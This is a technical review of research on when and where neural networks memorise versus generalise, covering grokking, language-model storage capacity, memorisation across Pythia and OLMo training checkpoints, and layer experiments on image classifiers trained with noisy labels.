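Song and Ye took grokking to begin at the smallest model size for which all ten training runs showed a delay between fitting the training set and generalising. Across ten primes, this size rose and fell almost exactly with the measured crossing, but it was typically about 32% smaller. If the same offset held at p = 113, consistent grokking would begin at around 165,000 parameters. The offset may arise because real answers are easier to fit than random ones, since a model that has learned part of the rule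 can predict some of them.

The curves cross again at a much larger model size, because the time to generalise keeps falling while the time to memorise, under the second law, can't fall below about three epochs. A larger prime brings the two crossings closer together, because the number of answers to memorise grows roughly with the square of the prime. The laws predict that the crossings meet at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), beyond which no model would consistently grok. In further experiments, the range of sizes that grokked shrank as the prime grew, and no size grokked consistently at 193, 197 or 199. There were five exceptions to the prediction, at primes of 173, 181 and 191.

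Whether a model generalises or memorises first thus depends on the sizes of the model and the dataset, even when the task and training method stay the same. More data favours generalising first, as it did for diffusion models. The laws do not transfer easily, because Song and Ye had to recalibrate the predicted size for each training setup. Their tests of deeper networks were also inconclusive, and their measure of generalisation time includes any time the model spends memorising along the way. Unlike ordinary text, modular division has a single exact rule that covers every example.

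### Capacity and the size of the dataset

Morris and colleagues also connect generalisation to storage capacity, but they compare datasets of different sizes instead of steps within a run. To measure capacity, they trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token carried 11 bits because it came from a vocabulary of 2,048, and the models had no pattern to help predict it. As the dataset grew, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

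Across models, the storage limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add storage. Song and Ye found a much lower figure of 0.785 bits, but their models stored only one answer per question and had a different design and training schedule, so neither number is a constant for transformers in general.

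Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. Models trained on small datasets memorised them and predicted new text badly. Loss on new text began to fall only once the dataset held more information than the model could store, at roughly 100,000 sequences. Unintended memorisation began to decline around the same point. One explanation they offer is that a model which cannot store every sequence separately has to share information between sequences, and what sequences have in common also helps it predict new text.

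"How much do language models memorize?" describes models as memorising until their capacity is full and then beginning to generalise, a change it calls "grokking". The change appears across separate models, each trained for a long time on a dataset of a different size. The comparison shows that a finished model generalises better if it trained on more data than it could store. A model trained on a huge dataset need not fill its capacity with individual passages before it learns general patterns. It might learn grammar from its first steps.

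For large models, the capacity estimate implies that memorisation must be selective. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter,

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits

2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits / 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

The model can thus hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The average per training token is tiny, but the model need not spread its storage evenly. If a model with good general knowledge of language needs 2 additional bits per token to store a passage word for word, the whole capacity would hold about 14 billion tokens. That is 0.1% of the training data, but as much text as 140,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. These figures are upper limits, because the same parameters must also hold the general knowledge. They are also extrapolated from models with at most 20 million parameters.

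Two further results fit the idea that the average passage leaves little trace in the model. When the deduplicated dataset was large enough, models completed training passages from their openings hardly more often than unseen passages, so nearly all of these completions came from generalisation. Morris and colleagues also tried to tell from a model's loss whether a passage had been in its training set. Their fitted formula predicts that this works no better than guessing at 100 or more training tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model has almost 1,900, though they checked the formula only on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

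Álvarez Lucendo (2026), in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, describes a sequence of Japanese words from the experiments by Morris and colleagues. It had the rarest vocabulary in the training set and the third-highest memorisation score of 260,000 sequences, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. Rare text can therefore take up a large share of the available storage, as the long-tail theory would suggest, but the score doesn't show that storing this sequence helped the model with any other text.

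The capacity limit also prevents such a model from following Feldman's optimal strategy, which is to fit every singleton. With 0.002 bits of capacity per token, it can fit only the singletons it can largely predict from general knowledge. It has to leave out many others, and the theorem gives the increase in generalisation error from each omission but not a way to choose which singletons to omit.

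### Memorisation in bursts

Capacity limits how much a model can store but does not determine what it stores first. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) tracked memorisation in language models trained for multiple epochs on mixtures of datasets. The models memorised each dataset in a distinct burst rather than steadily, and the bursts came in a consistent order. How recently a model had trained on a sequence did not explain whether the model had memorised it.

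Panwar and colleagues conclude that a model memorises a group of sequences when it learns a pattern they share. Patterns that were easy to learn tended to help on new data, while more complex ones did not. On this account, memorisation and generalisation can both result from the same process of learning patterns, and are not two separate phases. A model may memorise one part of its data before it has learned the pattern in another.

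Patterns can also slow memorisation. Álvarez Lucendo found conditions in which models memorised random token sequences faster than natural language. One proposed explanation is that a model has to identify a sequence before it can reproduce the rest. One or two tokens may be enough to identify a random sequence, but many English passages share openings, so the model may have to combine several scattered clues. Experiments with artificial data supported this explanation, but similar manipulations of natural text made no detectable difference.

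The effect of model size is less clear than the grokking experiments suggest. Panwar and colleagues found that larger models sometimes memorised data with weak or no patterns later than smaller ones did, which they call "overthinking". By contrast, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorise random binary sequences. The datasets and training methods differ, and it is not obvious which result would apply to odd passages in web text.

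Nguyen and colleagues attribute larger models' faster memorisation to a skill that develops during training. A model that has memorised many random sequences can memorise new ones more quickly, and even a one-layer transformer can learn to store a 100-bit sequence after a few repetitions. A model may therefore memorise more later in training because it has become better at memorising, rather than because it had to finish learning general patterns first.

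### Replayed text and rare contexts

Repetition can also make storing rare material a disadvantage. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied small language models with an added memory, a table that holds a learned vector for each sequence of two or three consecutive tokens (an n-gram). At every position, the model looks up the vectors for the latest tokens and uses them to help predict the next token. An AI agent had added such tables while searching for ways to improve a small model. They are also used at scale in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model released in 2026, whose memory has 196 billion parameters.

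In the main experiments, a model made repeated passes over about 50 million tokens. Training and validation loss fell together during the first pass. From the start of the second, training loss kept falling while validation loss stopped improving or rose. The gap between them widened abruptly at the start of each further pass, and Yu and colleagues named the effect after the fork shape of the two curves. Without the tables, the gap stayed small. In the agent's original setup, the model reached 1.68 bits per byte (lower is better) on validation text after 1,000 steps with the tables and 1.08 without them.

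Rare contexts contributed most of the gap. For two-token contexts, the gap was roughly proportional to frequency to the power of −0.25, so a context 16 times rarer had about twice the gap. The training data contains only a few of a rare context's possible continuations. The share of validation tokens that had never followed their context in training fell with context frequency at almost the same rate, with an exponent of −0.23.

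Repeated training on the same text makes plausible continuations that are missing from it less and less probable. Suppose a context occurs once in the training text, and the model gives the observed next token a probability of 0.4 and another plausible token 0.3. Training raises the first token's score in proportion to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and lowers the second's in proportion to 0.3. If the scores move by exactly these amounts, the ratio between the two probabilities grows by a factor of e^0.9 ≈ 2.5, from 1.3 to 3.3. Each further pass increases the ratio again.

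In an ordinary model, training on other contexts counteracts this, because similar contexts share weights and together show a wider range of continuations. The tables weaken that protection by giving each context its own vector. Yu and colleagues tested this by excluding the predictions for a random 2% of three-token contexts from training after the first pass. During the second pass, the gap on these contexts grew by 0.007 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1.018 nats when the model trained on them as usual. Almost all the damage to a context therefore came from repeating that context's own examples.

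The model without tables also became more confident about the continuations it had trained on, but the average probability it gave to continuations found only in the validation text rose from 0.013 to 0.06. So it could memorise and still get better at predicting continuations it had never seen in that context.

This seems at first to contradict the idea that memorising rare items helps. Forking shows that storing one continuation can harm a trained model when the context allows several. The harm fell mainly on rare contexts, which are the ones most worth storing according to the long-tail theory.

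The conflict is limited, because the damage came from repeating data. A single pass stored information about rare contexts in the tables without opening a large gap. When Yu and colleagues used a corpus 20 times larger and tables for three-token contexts only, the gap was just 0.13 nats after the second pass. Further training on small, repeated datasets widened it to 0.92 nats for code and 0.68 for mathematics, so the problem matters more for fine-tuning than for pretraining on mostly fresh text. Freezing the tables during this later training reduced the gap but did not remove it.

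Yu and colleagues also switched off the tables' contribution for rare contexts after the first pass, which reduced the gap. But the gap is validation loss minus training loss, so it can shrink simply because the model fits its training text less well. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model would have been better off without any memory of those contexts. A test of the long-tail theory would have to compare validation loss on rare contexts that have one right answer, such as the capital of a small country, with validation loss on rare contexts that have many, because storing the answer could help with the first kind and hurt with the second.

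Older language models based on n-gram counts dealt with this problem explicitly through smoothing, which reserves some probability for continuations that never appeared in the training text. When a context was too rare, they could fall back on a shorter one. Such a model retains the rare example but still allows other continuations.

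## Checkpoints from full-scale language model pretraining

A network that trains on noisy labels for many epochs can learn the general pattern first and fit the exceptions later, because it sees every exception repeatedly. A language model sees most of its pretraining text only once. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that developers usually pretrain large language models for around one epoch. Each batch is therefore mostly new text, so the training loss is close to a test loss and the two curves are unlikely to separate.

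Generalisation also emerges at different points in pretraining for different abilities. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, review evidence that a model's predictions follow the frequencies of single words very early in training, then those of word pairs, then those of triples. A model may handle subject–verb agreement long before it can do arithmetic. Whether memorisation comes before or after generalisation therefore depends on which ability we compare it with.

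Even a document that appears only once in the training data can share text with other documents. Duan and colleagues looked at held-out Wikipedia articles from the Pile, the text collection that the Pythia models trained on. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in these articles also occurred in the training data. For GitHub code, the figure was 76.9%.

### The earlier record

In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it as the most likely next token, given the true preceding text. On WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, larger models needed fewer epochs to memorise 90% of the training tokens. They also memorised more before overfitting began, which the team defined as the first epoch in which predictions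 on validation text got worse. As training went on, models forgot some of what they had memorised, but forgetting levelled off, and larger models retained more.

This measure is training accuracy, and it does not subtract what the model could have predicted without having seen the text. At 90%, most of it must be memorisation, since models of this kind score far lower on new text (those in the RealNews study predicted 31% of tokens in new articles). At lower levels, much of it may be generalisation, which matters for the team's larger dataset of 39 billion tokens, where repeated passes would have taken too much compute and they could use only low thresholds. The result shows that a model can memorise a lot while it is still improving on new text, but not which of the two started first.

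*Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, tested whether a passage's position in the training data affects memorisation. Memorised passages were no more common near the beginning or end of the data than in the middle. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues, the Pythia team had expected models to memorise more of the data seen late in training, and subsequent studies with better methods confirmed that expectation. One of these studies, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, separates a batch's effect immediately after the model trains on it from the effect that remains at the last checkpoint. The immediate effect was stronger early in training, but the effect of early batches also has more time to fade.

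Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which passages a large Pythia model would memorise. Partly trained checkpoints gave better predictions than fully trained smaller models, but they judged the method insufficient. Biderman, Khan and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2026.

Duan and colleagues' evidence on timing comes from membership inference, which means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Their best method, which compares the model's loss on a passage with a reference model's, rarely did much better than chance. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it ranked a random training passage above a random unseen one 56% of the time. The methods' performance rose roughly linearly with the number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

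To study timing, Duan and colleagues took 1,000 passages from the last 100 steps before each checkpoint and compared them with a fixed set of unseen passages. Guesses about which passages had been in the training data were near chance at first, improved rapidly over the next few thousand steps, and then slowly got worse. For one model, with 2.8 billion parameters, they stayed near chance throughout. Duan and colleagues suggest that a model initially predicts everything badly, then overfits because it has trained on little data for its size, and later generalises better. This fits the results on capacity in small models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite the study for the claim that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training. But one pass over the data took about 99,000 steps, so a rise within a few thousand steps suggests an earlier peak. The test also measures only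 how detectable a passage is within 100 steps of training on it, and that may not last.

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, whose training data is public, through 112 checkpoints. They collected the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million documents and ran the 32-token test for verbatim memorisation on every checkpoint. The final checkpoint reproduced 26,423 sequences, or 2.19%. Half of these were first reproduced by a checkpoint from the first 6% of training. The number of these sequences that the model could reproduce grew by about 666 per checkpoint in the first fifth of training and by 87 per checkpoint after that, then jumped by 4,177 at the end. They concluded that memorisation rates are highest early and at the end of training, and tentatively advised developers to put sensitive data in the middle.

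Leybzon and Kervadec's follow-up shows that the jump at the end is largely a selection effect. The model gains and loses the ability to reproduce many sequences from one checkpoint to the next, and the count includes only those it can reproduce at the final checkpoint. When they selected the sequences that the model could reproduce at the checkpoint 75% of the way through training, the jump moved to that point. Of those 24,687 sequences, the model could not reproduce 4,722 one checkpoint earlier and 4,538 one checkpoint later. It had been able to reproduce all but 129 of the 4,722 at some earlier checkpoint.

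### Completing passages before training on them

The early rise probably includes many sequences that OLMo could complete before it had trained on them. After 5,000 steps, OLMo had trained on about 1% of its data and could already reproduce 3,096 of the sequences. If each sequence occurred once, at a random point in training, the model would have trained on only about 11,000 of them by then. It would have had to memorise 28% of those to reproduce that many, whereas the finished model reproduced 2.19% of the full set. It could have completed unseen sequences because they were predictable or because it had trained on near-copies. Document openings often follow templates, and Leybzon and Kervadec removed only exact duplicates.

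Predictability would also explain two of their other observations. The final checkpoint could still reproduce 94% of the 3,096 early sequences, which they interpret as memories that "crystallised" early. But a model should also remain able to reproduce text that it can work out from general knowledge. They were puzzled, too, that the model often "re-memorised" sequences it had forgotten, even though the data contained few repeats. If two continuations are almost equally probable, small changes in the weights can switch the output back and forth between them.

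Models can complete text that they have never trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that models still completed after researchers had filtered those passages out of the training data. They include a calendar listing the days of December, the alphabet, and a list of US presidents with their terms of office.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* estimates how often the usual test labels predictable text as memorised. It counts a continuation as memorised only if the model finds it much more probable after its own opening than after random openings from the training data. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual test labels as memorised failed this stricter test. About 40% of a set of passages that each occurred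 only once in the training data also failed it. The metric may still misclassify some predictable text. For example, the next few days in a calendar are easy to predict after the right opening but improbable after a random one, so the metric would count them as memorised.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts memorised passages by their likely cause. A model recites passages that occur many times, reconstructs passages that follow a simple template, and recollects the rest. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the number of memorised passages grew throughout training, but more slowly than the amount of data. The share of recited passages fell, so repeated exposure to common text cannot be the only reason for the growth.

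### Splitting a change in loss into three factors

Eichin and colleagues used these categories in the most detailed study of timing so far. It covers six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and most of the figures below come from the model with 1 billion. For each model, they chose 128 sequences of 64 tokens, in four groups of 32:

| | More than five copies in the training data | At most five copies |
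|---|---|---|
| Final model completes it exactly | Recited | Recollected |
| Final model does not | Duplicated control | Control |

They left out code and passages with repeated phrases or many digits, which removes much of the text a model could reconstruct from a template.

Their method splits each change in a passage's loss into contributions from the different parts of a training update. Each contribution is

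change in loss = −(sensitivity × size × alignment).

Sensitivity is how strongly changes in the weights affect the loss on the passage. Size is how far this part of the update moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the direction that would reduce the passage's loss fastest, so it ranges from −1 to 1. For example, suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 2. An update from the passage itself with size 0.1 and alignment 0.3 lowers its loss by 0.06. An update from other text with size 1 and alignment −0.02 then raises the loss by 0.04, which undoes two thirds of the reduction.

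At every checkpoint, Eichin and colleagues added the passages to a batch and calculated the update that would follow. They did not look up the steps at which the model had trained on each passage. Pythia's developers did not save the optimiser's internal state, so the team estimated part of it and left out the momentum carried over from earlier steps. They acknowledge that both choices could bias the results.

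The groups differed most in alignment. Recited passages had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates, recollected passages about 0.25, and both control groups about 0.18. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, alignment would be close to 1 for any passage. It is lower here because the optimiser rescales each weight's update according to the size of recent gradients.

The rest of the training data also affected the groups differently. From about step 256, updates from other text tended to raise the loss on recited passages, and this effect grew during training. It stayed near zero for recollected passages and the controls. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other updates keep overwriting a model's memory of recited passages, which repeated copies must restore, while rare passages survive because other updates hardly affect them. The explanation is plausible, but the way the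 passages were selected favours it. If other text had overwritten a rare passage, the final model could not have completed it, and the passage would not have been in the recollected group.

### Does memorisation come before grammar?

The average loss on recited passages had diverged from that on the controls by step 256. The loss on recollected passages had done so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorised passages, almost twice the figure for the controls. To track grammar, Eichin and colleagues used BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They conclude that memorisation happens while basic linguistic ability is developing, or even before.

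The paper is inconsistent about when BLiMP scores, its measure of grammar, first plateau, giving around 10,000 steps in the results section and around 5,000 in the discussion. It gives the same two dates for when the model gets 80% of memorised tokens right. The two developments roughly coincide on either date, so the evidence for "during" is better than for "before".

The answer also depends on the measure. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each token right, it will complete 32 tokens in a row less than 0.1% of the time. By the strict 32-token test, the model could complete almost half of the memorised passages around the middle of training, which is about what a steady rate of memorisation would produce. Eichin and colleagues argue that memorisation is gradual and the strict test detects it late, which is reasonable. However, the tokens that a model gets right first may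 be those it can predict without remembering the passage.

A more serious objection is that the model had probably not trained on most of the rare passages when their loss separated from that of the controls. The training data was shuffled, so we can estimate the chance that at least one copy of a passage had occurred by a given step, taking one pass as 99,000 steps:

| Copies in the training data | By step 256 | By step 1,000 | By step 10,000 |
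|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 5% | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 23% | 64% | over 99% |

Even if all 32 recollected passages had five copies, the model would have trained on only one or two of them by step 1,000, too few to explain a clear difference in average loss. Either the passages were easier to predict from the start, or the model had trained on near-copies that the count of exact copies did not include. Either way, the early gap is not evidence that the model had memorised these particular passages.

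Two other results from Eichin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Passages that were later memorised already had higher alignment with their own updates at the start of training, when the model could not have stored any of them. A simple classifier trained to tell memorised passages from controls was also right 67–69% of the time up to step 256, compared with 50% for guessing. For rare passages at least, it was probably detecting a property of the text. By step 10,000, its accuracy had risen to 84.4% using the loss alone and 90.6% when it also used the factors from the decomposition. The classifier is useful for forecasting which passages a model will memorise, but it can be accurate before the model has memorised them.

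Another problem is that Eichin and colleagues took the controls from the end of the training data, so most checkpoints came before the model had trained on those copies. The memorised passages could come from anywhere in the data. By the middle of training, the model would have trained on many of the memorised passages but few of the rare controls. The groups therefore differ in exposure as well as in whether the model eventually memorised them.

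The appendix does not test predictability, but a design described in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) could. The researchers took 1,000 passages that the language model OLMo-2-1B had memorised, removed every exact copy from the training data, trained the model again, and measured how many of the passages the new model could complete at different points in training. Applying this design to the passages in the Pythia study would show how much of the early gap remains when the model never trains on them.

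The conclusion is more credible for recited passages. A passage with 100 copies had probably appeared by step 1,000, and one with thousands of copies would have appeared many times. The study does not show when memorisation begins for rare passages, which matter most to the long-tail theory.

### Lower layers and the effect of removing weights

Eichin and colleagues also measured the three factors layer by layer. The loss on memorised passages was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where the passages were also most aligned with their own updates. Interference from other text affected recited passages mainly in the lowest four layers. These findings count against the idea that lower layers generalise and higher layers memorise.

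To test whether the identified weights mattered, the team ranked them by how much they had contributed to lowering the loss on memorised passages, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero in the final model. When the ranking used only checkpoints up to step 2,000, removing one weight in 5,000 brought the number of exact completions close to zero. With later checkpoints, removing one in 50,000 was enough. These smaller interventions raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1. When the team removed weights from the input embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers), the model's general performance broke down along with its recall of memorised passages.

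This is good evidence that exact recall depends on a small set of weights, but not that those weights store the passages. By step 2,000, there was at most a 10% chance that the model had trained on a given passage with five copies in the data. Yet disabling weights ranked at that step could still stop the finished model from recalling rare passages. The weights are therefore more likely to belong to a general mechanism that the model later uses to recall many passages.

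Another experiment supports this reading. It involved attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. With a single first-layer head switched off, the 1-billion-parameter model could still reproduce only 5 recited passages and 1 recollected passage. Its loss on control passages also rose by about 0.25, which means the probability it gave the correct token fell by around 22% on a geometric average. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

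The strict test exaggerates the effect of such interventions. If removing some weights left the model with a 90% chance of getting each token right, it would complete only about 3% of the passages exactly, despite retaining most of its memory of them. The evidence on where the model stores passages is also mixed. Alignment was highest in the MLP layers, which process each position separately, but most of the weights in the successful interventions were in attention layers. The part of a network that changes most when it trains on a passage isn't necessarily the part it uses to recall that passage. Other work on where language models store passages uses more direct interventions.

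### Memorisation first in OLMoE?

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report a clearer order, with memorisation first and generalisation later. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The model memorised different groups of training text at different times, and its performance on related benchmark questions improved only later. The delay was longer for mathematics and code than for common-sense questions, and longer for text that the model memorised late. Li and colleagues call this "local grokking", after grokking, the delayed generalisation found in small models.

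Memorisation and generalisation both have unusual meanings here. A text counts as memorised once the model's loss on it is low and stays close to its final value. The team acknowledges that this can happen before the model has trained on the text, because the model can combine what it has learned from other text. Such a case would count as generalisation in most of the studies above. Here, generalisation means answering benchmark questions correctly after a short round of instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions.

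The delay is therefore between predicting text well and answering questions well. A model might predict most words of a mathematical proof, because the notation and phrasing are familiar, long before it can solve a new problem, and it would not need to have memorised particular proofs to do so. The usual test for grokking compares performance on training examples with performance on unseen examples of the same kind. In a single pass through the training data, loss on comparable unseen text would probably fall at about the same time as loss on the training text, so this test would show no delay.

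The analysis also makes a delay easier to find because it focuses on texts that the model memorised early, which leaves more time for a later improvement. Li and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by the checkpoint after which the model always answered them correctly, then paired each group of questions with a group of similar training texts. They had ten checkpoints, so they could date each change only to within about a tenth of training.

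Their measurements inside the model do not depend on the benchmarks. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model sent different texts through increasingly similar sequences of experts, so its internal processing was still becoming more uniform. This is a useful finding about how general processing develops, but it does not show that the model had first stored the texts individually.

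### Controlling when a passage appears

When researchers know the order of the training data, they can use checkpoints to draw conclusions about cause and effect. Developers shuffle the data, so the order in which the model sees passages is random. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* relies on this in its difference-in-differences method, which compares the model's improvement on a batch it has trained on with its improvement on held-out text. In an invented example, if the average log-probability of the batch rises by 0.30 and that of the held-out text rises by 0.02, the estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.28. The method assumes that the two would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither, which random shuffling makes plausible. Because it measures improvement, the method does not count text as memorised just because it was already easy to predict.

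This gives an average for a batch rather than a date for any single passage. It also cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of content, because developers do not assign the number of copies at random. Licences, for example, occur often and use standard wording, so a model may reproduce them early for both reasons. Leybzon and Kervadec, and Eichin and colleagues, selected passages because the final model reproduces them, which adds the biases described above.

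Experiments that insert passages into the training data can deal with these problems. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with the Llama 3.2 design in a single pass over about 103 billion tokens. The data included book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. They first scored the excerpts with a model that had not trained on the books, removed any it already seemed to know, and balanced the groups so that excerpts with many copies were no more predictable than those with few. Exact recall became common only after many repetitions. With ordinary left-to-right training, fewer than 1% of the tested passages met even a lenient criterion, a 0.1% chance of producing the next 32 tokens exactly. Because the groups were equally predictable, the effect of repetition is much clearer here than in the Pythia and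 OLMo studies. However, they tested only the finished models, so the experiment can't show when during training the memorisation happened.

In a footnote, Duan and colleagues say the ideal test of timing is to train several models and insert the same passages at different steps, but they considered this too expensive. *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built for research on memorisation, includes six models of this kind. Each has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, with the inserted passages appearing only during certain periods of training. Comparing these models can show whether the same text is memorised more strongly when it appears early or late, which no single training run can show.

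Even this design would not show whether a model needs grammar before it can memorise rare sentences. To test that, researchers would have to change when the model learns grammar and see whether the timing of memorisation also changes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues describe a similar experiment on two other developments. In it, researchers changed when a language model developed an internal representation of syntax, and confirmed that the representation caused a later jump in grammatical ability.

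## Layer experiments on image classifiers

Checkpoints can show when a network memorises an example, but to find out where, researchers have to examine or change individual layers. They have done this mostly with image classifiers. Two studies from 2021 made it the usual view that earlier layers generalise and later layers memorise. One recorded the layer at which each image's classification settles, and the other measured how networks group mislabelled images at each layer. In 2023, a third study changed single layers and concluded that memorisation does not happen mainly in the last layers.

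### The layer at which a prediction settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced a measure called prediction depth. Calculating it for one image takes three steps:

1. Run all the training images through the trained network and record their representations (lists of numbers) at the input, after selected layers and at the output.
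2. At each of these points, find the 30 training images whose representations are closest to that of the image under study, and let their labels vote.
3. Find the earliest layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final answer. This layer is the prediction depth.

Suppose a network has memorised the false label "dog" for a picture of a cat. The votes are "cat" at the input and layer 1, "dog" at layer 2, "cat" at layer 3, and "dog" from layer 4 onwards. The prediction depth is 4 rather than 2 because the vote changes back to "cat" at layer 3.

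Baldock and colleagues trained three network designs on four image datasets. Predictions for typical images settled in early layers, while those for mislabelled and visually confusing images settled in late ones. The layer at which a prediction settles, called its prediction depth, was similar across training runs and similar designs. Researchers still use prediction depth to measure how difficult an image is, as in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

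Images whose predictions settled in later layers also tended to be learned later in training. This is clearest in a network that Baldock and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. During training, the network first assigned many mislabelled images to their true class and later switched to the false labels. In the finished network, the votes for these images likewise changed from the true class in earlier layers to the false label in later ones.

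Prediction depth can differ for the same image depending on whether the network trained on it. Baldock and colleagues used this to sort difficult images into types, which they illustrated with CIFAR-10's birds:

| | Settles early when in the training set | Settles late when in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| **Settles early when held out** | Easy: small garden birds | Looks like another class: birds against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
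| **Settles late when held out** | Ambiguous without its label: ostriches | Ambiguous: unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Mislabelled images belong in the top right cell and rare kinds of bird in the bottom right. When the network trains on these images, its predictions for both kinds settle in late layers, so prediction depth in training does not separate worthless exceptions from the rare but valid examples in the long-tail theory. Holding the images out of training helps to separate them, because the prediction for a mislabelled cat then settles early, on "cat", while the prediction for a rare bird still settles late.

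A more basic problem is that prediction depth shows the layer where an answer becomes visible, which may not be the layer where the network stores the information. Suppose a picture of a cat is mislabelled "dog". In the early layers it lies near other cats, most of them labelled "cat", so the vote will usually be "cat" whatever those layers have stored. An early layer could add a small signal specific to this picture but too weak to change its neighbours. If later layers amplified the signal until the picture lay among the dogs, its prediction depth would be late, yet removing the signal from the early layer would erase the memorised label.

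### Regrouping in the last layers

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained several networks on CIFAR-100 after randomising the labels of half the images. Training lasted up to 1,000 epochs, until the networks had fitted nearly all the labels. The main results come from VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three linear layers. Convolutional layers detect local patterns in an image.

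At any layer, the images of one class form a cloud of points. Stephenson and colleagues estimated how easily a flat boundary could divide these clouds into two randomly chosen groups. This is easier when the clouds are compact, vary in few directions and have uncorrelated centres. They applied the measure to the noisy examples twice, grouping them first by false label and then by true class.

When test accuracy was at its peak, the true classes of the noisy examples were about as easy to separate as those of new images, and separation improved with depth. When the noisy examples were grouped by their false labels, their separability was at the theoretical minimum in every layer. By the end of training, the last few layers separated the false-label groups much better and the true classes less well. The early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the noisy examples by true class. The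 change with depth was abrupt, and the other networks showed a similar pattern.

To test whether the late layers caused the loss of accuracy on new images, Stephenson and colleagues used layer rewinding, which resets one layer's weights to an earlier checkpoint and leaves the rest of the trained network unchanged. Rewinding VGG-16's last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of the best that early stopping had achieved. This "late" layer is followed by three linear layers, which kept their final weights. In ResNet-18, rewinding the last convolutional layer worked best when they returned it to its random starting weights. The benefit must have come from removing what the layer had learned, since random weights contain no general features to restore.

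Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels for varying numbers of epochs, froze the layers up to a chosen point, and retrained the rest from scratch on clean labels. When they froze more layers, test accuracy peaked after fewer epochs of noisy training and then fell further. However, freezing more layers leaves fewer to retrain on clean labels, which may explain part of the difference.

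Bai and colleagues used the finding to design a method that trains later layers for fewer epochs on the noisy data. With half the labels changed, the method reached 75.9% test accuracy, compared with 70.8% for ordinary early stopping. This shows that treating layers differently by depth is useful in practice, but it does not establish that late layers store the false labels.

### Three tests of single layers

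In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the usual view directly. They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN for 50 epochs, with 10% of the labels changed to a wrong class.

The first experiment compared gradients, which show how strongly examples act to change each layer's weights. The noisy tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient as the other nine tenths, but in nearly the opposite direction. This was true throughout the network, and no layer stood out as receiving more from noisy examples than from clean ones.

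This result is weak evidence about where memorisation takes place. In the earlier example with 1,000 dogs, the gradients from correct and wrong labels on the shared features cancel once the network's probabilities match the label frequencies. Two sets of gradients that nearly cancel must be similar in size and opposite in direction, and this can happen in every layer before the network has memorised anything.

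The second test was layer rewinding. The networks' predictions matched fewer than 20% of the noisy labels before epoch 30, but rewinding the finished networks' final layers to earlier checkpoints hardly reduced accuracy on these labels. Which layers mattered depended on the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, the third group of layers was the most important on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The layers that mattered for noisy examples also mattered for clean ones.

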